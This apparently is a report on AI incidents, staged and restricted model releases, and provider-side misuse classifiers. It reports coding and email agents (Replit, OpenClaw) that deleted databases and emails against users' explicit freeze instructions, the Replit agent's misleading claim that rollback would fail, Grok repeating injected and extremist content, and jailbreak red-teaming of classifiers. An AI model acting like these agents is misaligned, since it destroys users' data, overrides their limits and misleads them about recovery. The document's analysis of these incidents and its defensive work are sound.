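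The July incident was worse. Over the holiday weekend around 4 July, xAI deliberately told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as long as it could support them. A separate update went live late on 7 July, and the next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, 2025) reports that Grok also posted detailed instructions for raping users of X.

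xAI blamed the update rather than the deliberate changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation. The update had accidentally added a set of old instructions, and these stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI's staff ran experiments on the instructions and singled out three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human". As a result, xAI said, Grok repeated the extremist views already in a thread when it should have refused.

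Only the first passage looks obviously risky. Matching the tone of a post is an ordinary instruction for a sociable chatbot, and a reviewer might well have approved it. It became dangerous when the post was extremist, so reviewers would have had to test the instructions on extremist threads as well as read them.

xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Its earlier promise of publication had not revealed the problem. Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the whole published history of Grok's prompts. Anyone who checked GitHub before the incident would have read different instructions from the ones the model received. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

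In July, US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). Replying to another group of lawmakers, the company's head of legal affairs called the incident "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider.

Publishing the system prompts did give outsiders some evidence about the effect of xAI's deliberate changes that didn't depend on the company's word. The Decoder reported that The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different prompts xAI had used over the year. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but took a position under the July one. The Times couldn't test the accidental changes this way because they had never been made public.

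Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to steer Grok between two political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model for a prompt to fix (Maginative (2025)).

Grok 4, released that month, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the internet, found the viral posts about the earlier incident and called itself "MechaHitler" again. When people asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis (Willison, 2025) and said that a fix to the model itself was coming (The Decoder, 2025).

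### Text copied from user profiles

Grok also produced offensive posts in August 2026, this time without any known change to its prompt. Users put false accusations about Musk and calls for his assassination in their own X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profile text, which it did in public replies. X removed the posts and banned some of the accounts, but xAI made no formal statement, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*.

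The only explanation came from Grok, which told users there had been a "prompt-injection glitch". In a prompt injection, a model follows an instruction hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. That description fits loosely at best, because the users had openly asked for the repetition and the offensive words came mainly from the profiles. Grok's answer is also weak evidence, since a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what went wrong.

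These users wanted Grok to post something offensive, so better instructions would have had to withstand people trying to get round them. A check on the finished reply would be more direct, because it would apply wherever the words came from. During the July 2025 incident, xAI had said it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted it (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). Either that check didn't cover calls for murder or it missed them.

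### Limits that users gave to agents

In the Bing and Grok cases, the company wrote the instructions. With agents, the user often writes the important one.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist (2025)). The agent deleted his live production database, then told him that rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

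Lemkin's instructions were clear, so bad wording doesn't explain the deletion. But they may no longer have been in the agent's input when it acted. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but that doesn't settle the question, for the same reason that Grok's account of its glitch doesn't settle what caused the glitch.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible" and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so an agent working on new code couldn't reach the live data. It also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

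Replit's rollback feature also reverts the conversation with the agent, according to the company's documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025). A user who rolls back may therefore have to repeat any rules they gave after the point they return to.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a similar failure with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it with commands from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

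The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The small inbox couldn't have revealed this problem if it never triggered that summarizing step.

Her explanation is plausible, since the agent in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment sometimes failed in the same way. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had deleted every such instruction she could find in OpenClaw's files beforehand, but she thought she might have missed one.

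Lemkin and Yue had both written a safety condition, so neither was careless in the sense of leaving one out. The weakness was that each agent could still do what its user had forbidden.

### Which remedy fits which failure

| Incident | Author of the condition | How it failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Microsoft | The conversation outweighed it | Limits on turns, then more use of classifiers |
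| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | Someone changed it without approval | Review, monitoring and published prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | An update added old, badly written lines | Removal of the old code, new published prompt |
| Grok, August 2026 | xAI | It didn't stop Grok from repeating users' text | Deleted posts and banned accounts |
| Replit, July 2025 | Customer | The agent acted against it, for unknown reasons | Separate databases, planning-only mode |
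| OpenClaw, February 2026 | User | Compaction removed it, according to the user | User stopped the agent at her computer |

Rewriting a prompt is the right fix for bad wording and takes effect quickly, but it doesn't help when an instruction has dropped out of the text. It also can't fully offset a model's underlying tendencies, as Musk found.

Reviewing prompt changes guards against an employee editing the prompt on their own, as happened in May 2025, but only if reviewers see the complete text that reaches the model. The July lines arrived through an update to other code, so a reviewer who looked only at edits to the published prompt would have missed them. Internal review also can't cover rules that customers type during a session.

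Shortening sessions suits a chatbot that drifts during long conversations. Microsoft's software supplied the metaprompt again with every message, so clearing the conversation removed the text that had caused the drift and kept the rules. Clearing the conversation with Yue's agent would have made things worse, because it would have removed her rule too. An agent also can't sort a large inbox in five turns unless its software divides the work and includes the rule in each part.

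Removing permissions works regardless of why the instruction failed. Repeating the rule after compaction didn't fully protect the inbox in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but an agent without permission to delete would have deleted nothing. Yue wanted only suggestions at that stage, so read-only access to her mail would have been enough.

Read-only access also prevents the agent from clearing out the inbox once the user approves its suggestions, so either the user does it by hand or the software grants permission for that one step. If the software requires approval through a button that the agent can't press, the rule no longer depends on the agent's memory. Users may still approve without looking, particularly after weeks without a problem.

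A chatbot that only writes text has fewer permissions to remove, but it doesn't need permission to publish unchecked. During the July incident, xAI stopped the damage by pausing Grok's replies on X. A classifier that screens each reply before it appears can block bad replies without pausing all of them, though it will miss some and block some good ones.

### How much these incidents can tell

xAI's accounts of its own failures are hard to verify. The company didn't identify who changed the prompt in May, and outsiders have only its word that old code caused the July posts. Yue was more open about what she didn't know, but hers is still one user's diagnosis.

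The reported severity of an incident can also change as people retell it. For Yue's inbox, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, while TechBriefly puts the number at more than 200. By March, a speaker at Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair, was telling the audience that the agent had deleted her entire inbox (Fortune, 2026). OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, lists permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back.

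The largest gap is the lack of any count of uneventful use. If people use a product N times, a share f of those uses goes wrong and someone publicises a share r of the failures, the expected number of known incidents is

N · f · r

The number of publicised incidents doesn't give the failure rate unless the number of conversations and the share of failures that became public are also known. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft called the disturbing Bing conversations "literally a handful" among about a million testers (WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023)). But most testers never had a long conversation. According to Microsoft's data, about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which would be 10,000 conversations if each tester had one. Ten publicised failures among those would mean a failure rate of 0.1% if every failure became public, and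 10% if only one in a hundred did.

Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who the user is. Roose and the Associated Press reporter wrote for large audiences, and Yue's job made her story attractive to journalists. Someone without such an audience whose agent deletes 200 emails may restore them from a backup and tell nobody.

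## The record of staged and restricted releases

Developers can limit who gets a model and when. In a staged release, they make a model, or larger versions of it, available in steps. In a restricted release, they give access only to approved users. Both guard against careless and malicious users, since people without access can't use the model.

These decisions are rough natural experiments, meaning changes that nobody arranged for research but that researchers can still learn from. The benefit of holding a model back is

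harm after immediate release − harm after delayed release

A model is released either in stages or all at once, so measuring the benefit of staging requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. But during the delay before full release, a developer can learn what the model can do, who wants to misuse it and how well the safeguards work.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI worried people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so OpenAI released them from smallest to largest.

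| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announcement and research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on release strategy |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

OpenAI wanted to apply what it learned from each model size before releasing the next, and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. It also gave four universities and research centres early access to the larger models. These partners could use the models only for approved research and couldn't pass them on. They had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it.

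Some of the partners' results were reassuring. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news articles picked from the model's best output. People found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real New York Times articles. When the researchers automated the process and stopped picking the best samples, the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it, which was a good reason to think the final release would add little danger.

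Other results were more worrying. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the model fairly quickly began to produce text that matched each ideology. An existing detector of machine-written text recognised only a small share of the output. OpenAI's own detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model, but its accuracy depended on how the text was generated.

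OpenAI's staff also watched public forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but found no sign of working code or large campaigns. This discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that they had minimal evidence of misuse. They added that governments and sophisticated criminals would be hard to observe, and that a staged release mostly affects people with low or moderate skills.

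Replications of GPT-2 accidentally allowed a rough comparison between withholding a model and making it available. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated it. The Munich student decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, but the Brown group published theirs in August, partly to show that replication was possible. Anyone could therefore get a similar model during the last few months of the delay, and OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse.

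This makes it doubtful that the last part of the delay prevented much. It may also mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, in which case the whole delay prevented little. The evidence is not enough to tell, because misuse would be absent whether the model was harmless or the precaution worked, and OpenAI monitored only public discussion. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

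A staged release also fails if the developer loses control of the next stage. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also notes that staged releases have no standard length.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. A board could also find testers the developer wouldn't have thought of.

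### Keeping the weights

OpenAI couldn't take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. With GPT-3, released in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and let approved customers send requests under its rules. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treats this as an early example of a general method in which the developer keeps the weights and sets the terms of use. The method is meant to prevent both deliberate and accidental harm by users.

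Structured access combines two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who can use a model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses can refuse customers who plan to use it for diagnosis, without removing medicine from the training data. The other kind stops users from modifying or rebuilding the model to escape these limits.

Publishing an incomplete model doesn't achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers released their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they were worried about offensive replies. Users either couldn't run it or found substitute code online and got the complete chatbot.

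A developer that hosts its model can change the terms later or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. The usual objection is that this gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that other organisations could make the access decisions, or governments could regulate them. By June 2026, the US government was closely involved in such decisions.

### Claude Mythos Preview for selected defenders

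Most of the restricted releases of 2026 concerned computer security, where finding and repairing a flaw takes much the same skill as exploiting it.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic | No general release planned |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 | Nobody | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
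| 12 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Nobody, then approved US organisations | US Commerce Department | Two weeks offline, then restricted |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | The public, without the most advanced cyber functions | OpenAI | Open-ended |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | OpenAI | Open-ended |
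| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | A limited group | Google | Open-ended |
| 30 November | New Anthropic models | No general release | Anthropic | Until its misuse classifiers improve |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the April decision to the company's belief that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic.

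Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to build better safeguards first and test them on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

It published some evidence of the danger. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had patched both flaws before the announcement.

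In its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some came from Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security reported that this scan produced 23,019 issues, of which 6,202 counted as high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms assessed 1,752 of the high or critical issues and found more than 90% were real.

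Not all of the vulnerabilities were as serious as the model had rated them. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that 1,094 were confirmed as high or critical, which would be about 62% of those assessed. The security company VulnCheck also questioned the severity ratings, which Claude had assigned. One group of findings VulnCheck describes included three false positives, an ordinary bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

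Repairs were much slower than discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 1,596 flaws, of which only 97 had confirmed patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. That is about 15 patches a week since 7 April, and at that pace the other 1,499 would take almost two more years. The pace probably increased, because many of the reports were new and maintainers need time to respond. The count seems to leave out fixes the partners made in their own products.

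These figures are weak evidence of the restriction's own effect. If Anthropic had released the model publicly, far more defenders could have used it to search their code. The restriction's added benefit was the attacks it prevented, which nobody can count. The restriction can only have helped where someone patched the software before attackers got a similar model.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 organisations with access were at most about one in a thousand of those expected to need them.

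### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The same announcement said that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, which ran without some of the safeguards. Anthropic described Fable's safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model (Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*). That claim could be consistent with the earlier announcement, because safeguards can be more effective than all previous ones and still not be highly robust.

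On 2 June, President Trump had already ordered agencies to build a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this didn't go far enough and that the government should require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

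Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

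The company could withdraw the model because it held the weights, whereas nobody could have withdrawn a model that people had already downloaded. The order concerned only some users, but the company shut the model down for everyone because it didn't know enough about who its users were.

The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. The method worked on only some kinds of request. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that the information it produced was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

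Anthropic said that other public models could already do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. It also said nobody had shown it a case in which the method led to a harmful result (The National). More than a hundred executives, security experts and academics signed an open letter objecting to the government's action.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in the industry believed the order had a factual basis, and called it "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the government wanted to beat China (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*,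 an Associated Press report).

The government's case is harder to assess because officials disclosed no specific threat, though they may have had classified evidence. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Stamos's criticism has some credibility because he had seen an analysis of the research, but he works for a company that sells AI security. The public couldn't check either side's account.

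If Stamos and Anthropic are right, the shutdown protected very little, because an attacker could have used another model. It also took a tool away from defenders.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some trusted US organisations. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations in the United States, although partners from more than 15 countries had just joined Project Glasswing to use the earlier model.

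The Atlantic Council thinks export controls were the wrong tool. They normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, but this order suspended a whole service for a whole class of users. The government also negotiated the settlement privately, so other developers couldn't learn from it what would get their models suspended or restored.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the vetting framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model to only about 20 customers at first. It released the model publicly on 9 July.

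Accounts differ on how much the government controlled. The Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had approved the customers. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, carrying a Reuters report). His objection suggests that the government did more than receive a list.

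OpenAI objected to the process more than to the delay. It said government access of this kind shouldn't become the long-term default, because that could keep new tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners. OpenAI also said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI admitted that unforeseen risks could arise, especially if people combined the model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for its phased release and stronger safeguards.

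The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI said it would keep testing during that time, but the government published nothing about what it checked or why it was satisfied. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the delay led to any fix or safeguard that a public release on 26 June would have lacked.

The legal basis for the vetting framework is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a process for AI companies to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The framework was due on 1 August.

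News reports differ on when the 30 days fall. The Associated Press says they come before the public release, while Reuters says they come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. Under the Reuters version, even selected defenders would have to wait for the government to finish. A developer that then ran its own preview would delay the public release by more than 30 days.

The White House decided to keep the framework secret, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that the administration still hadn't released it. Several basic matters were unknown to the public:

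- which models the framework covers
- who is allowed to read it
- how the government assesses a model, and what result would count as a failure
- how the government chooses the organisations that get early access
- whether a developer can share the model with foreign governments

The process is formally voluntary, but De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks developers probably comply because resisting would have worse consequences, and the order against Anthropic had just shown how severe those could be. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Even before the order, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had criticised the framework for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

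There are decent reasons to keep part of such a review secret. Attackers could learn from published tests which capabilities to look for, and developers could train their models to pass those tests. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. But she points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. With a similar threshold for AI, developers would know whether they need a review without seeing the test.

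The Atlantic Council would rather have Congress pass a law, because a later administration can easily undo an executive order. Amodei had also asked for mandatory testing two days before the government suspended his company's models. So both he and Altman supported government tests in some form, and the disagreement was mostly about who should decide and by what rules.

### The autumn decisions

From September, the developers themselves announced most of the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public early that month but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Restricting one capability instead of the whole model lets programmers get help with ordinary code without waiting, but it only works if the software can distinguish an advanced cyber request from an ordinary one.

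On 30 September, Google said it would, for the time being, release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). By then all three companies had restricted some part of their most capable models.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Vetting customers wouldn't have solved this problem, because the concern was that the model might act against the wishes of even a careful, trustworthy customer.

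Anthropic gradually widened access for security work. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals stronger cyber capabilities and less restrictive classifiers. There are now three levels of access, and the members of Project Glasswing are moving to the Specialized Access level.

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches, and the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model.

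News reports confused the release pause with another delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, connects the six weeks to the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, both say the six weeks apply to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which moved from November to January. The release pause depends on better classifiers and has no fixed length.

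According to Mathur, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. The delay put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier, so investors were watching. These circumstances make it less likely that the delays were only for show, though Amodei said openly that he hoped they would pressure competitors to do the same.

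In April, Anthropic had planned to develop its safeguards on a weaker model before making anything like Mythos widely available. It did release Fable 5 and later updates to it. But at the time of the pause, nearly eight months after restricted release began under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's classifiers were still not good enough for the next models. The safeguards may well have improved a lot in that time, but the models had improved too, which raised the standard the safeguards had to meet.

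### Whether holding back was worth it

The case for delay is strongest for Mythos Preview. Anthropic published concrete examples of what the model could do, and outside firms confirmed that most of a large sample of its findings were real. Defenders could use the delay to patch flaws, and each patch permanently removes a flaw, whichever model an attacker later uses. The case for Fable's shutdown was weaker, because the public evidence of danger was thin and defenders lost access along with everyone else.

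Restricting access can also leave flaws undiscovered, a harm that is easy to miss. A hospital that would have found a flaw with a public model, but didn't get early access, looks the same as one without the flaw until someone attacks it. Small organisations are probably worst off, because they rarely maintain software that millions of people depend on and so have little claim to a place in a programme of 200. They still benefit when a large supplier patches software they use, as long as they install the update.

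Governments may know about threats that a company can't see, and a company has a commercial interest in calling its own model safe. But a government that picks customers in private can favour its friends or punish a company it dislikes. It was hard not to suspect this in Anthropic's case, because in March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. A neutral board like the one suggested in 2021 would reduce the problem only if it published its criteria.

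Better evidence about the benefits wouldn't be very hard to collect. Anthropic admitted organisations to Project Glasswing in two large groups, about eight weeks apart. Someone could compare the first 50 organisations with the 150 that had to wait, counting the flaws each group patched and the attacks it suffered. But the comparison would be unfair, because the first group included some of the world's largest technology companies. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could make the groups much more alike by choosing the order of admission at random.

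Such a comparison would measure how much access helps defenders. It wouldn't measure how many attacks were prevented by withholding the model from everyone else, because attackers can strike organisations in either group. The evidence on prevented attacks is still mostly what OpenAI had in 2019, when it monitored for misuse and saw little.

Limiting access also doesn't make the approved users careful. Hubinger and colleagues worried about one careless member of a single team, but many thousands of people at 200 organisations may have access to Mythos Preview. An engineer could ask it to test a system and forget to say which machines are out of bounds. A restricted release makes such mistakes rarer because fewer people can make them, but each mistake involves a model that the developer considers too dangerous for the public.

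## Tests of access controls that do not depend on the user's prompt

Companies that host their own models choose who gets access and also add provider-side safeguards, which run on the company's servers and apply regardless of what the prompt includes or omits. People can still try to get past these safeguards, and several groups have measured how long that takes.

### What happens to one request

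Someone might ask a hosted model to find a flaw in a hospital's server and write a program that exploits it. That person could be a criminal, or a tester hired by the hospital who forgot to ask whether the server was in use.

The provider first looks up the account. The tester passes because nothing is wrong with their identity. The criminal may also pass by using a false name or someone else's account, but a strict identity check makes it harder for them to return after a ban.

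The account's permission tier then determines which models and functions the account can use. The tier stops both senders if neither is approved for advanced security work, but if the tester is approved, the tier no longer protects the hospital from the tester's mistake.

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. It works well against carelessness because no operator has to remember to include it, but less well against criminals, who can reword the request and try again.

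If a request gets through, the model's safety training may lead it to refuse. This training stops some requests from both kinds of user, but Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it. While the model writes, an output classifier checks the answer and can cut it off partway. This helps when an innocent question leads to a dangerous answer, which can easily happen to a careless user.

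After a conversation ends, the provider can look for patterns across many requests. This review mainly targets malicious users, who may split a job into pieces that look harmless one at a time. It often comes too late for the first victims. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarises Anthropic's report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, attackers had already breached 14 of the 42 European targets they were tracking. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

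Finally, the provider can suspend the account. A criminal may open another if the identity check is weak. A suspension could interrupt the tester's useful work, and the tester would probably learn as much from a warning.

All of these controls cover only what the provider considers dangerous, so they would not have saved Summer Yue's emails.

### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic's misuse classifiers start from a written constitution, a set of rules describing which content to block and which to allow. (This is separate from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude itself.) *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how researchers use the rules to generate many artificial examples, alter these to add variety, and train the classifier on them along with many harmless inputs and outputs, so that it learns to allow harmless content. If a new threat appears, the researchers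 can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

Anthropic revised its biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it couldn't yet reliably tell dangerous questions from harmless ones and didn't want to delay the whole model by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts for comments. They used the new constitution to produce training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still reacted to dangerous research.

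The 2025 system used two classifiers that worked separately, one checking the user's request and the other checking the model's answer as it was written. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some answers looked harmless alone but were clearly dangerous when read with the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then checks the answer in small batches, taking the request into account.

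The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap check can afford false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second look and not to a refusal. If it costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive check costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges needs both, the average cost is

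c₁ + e · c₂

In their first version, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and about 10% of exchanges needed the second check. The average per exchange was therefore about 0.43 · c₂, and the first check accounted for 77% of it.

They then replaced the cheap check with a linear probe, which uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. If ψₜ stands for these numbers at token t, the probe's score is

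zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

where W and b are learned in training and a higher score means that harm is more likely. In an example using Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needed about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than a small separate classifier. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges going on to the second check, the average cost fell to about 0.055 · c₂, roughly an eighth of the previous version's.

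Training a probe to work in the middle of an answer is harder than it sounds. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a dangerous exchange can begin with the same words as a harmless one. If training pushed the probe to call every token of a dangerous exchange harmful, it would learn to distrust ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight proportional to

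exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Tokens that already look harmful count most, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer. When an exchange needs the second check, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the separate classifier's.

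OpenAI has adopted a similar design. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, GPT-5.6 has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it may continue. A fast classifier also sorts every conversation by topic and sends those about biology or computer security to a slower model, which checks them against OpenAI's policy.

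### Attacks, refusals and cost

Cunningham and colleagues had people try to defeat four versions of Anthropic's system. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous area. They had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

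| System | High-risk finds | Attempts | Finds per million attempts | Cost compared with the first row | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

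The newest system clearly takes less compute to run, but it is less certain that it is harder to defeat than the oldest. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed.

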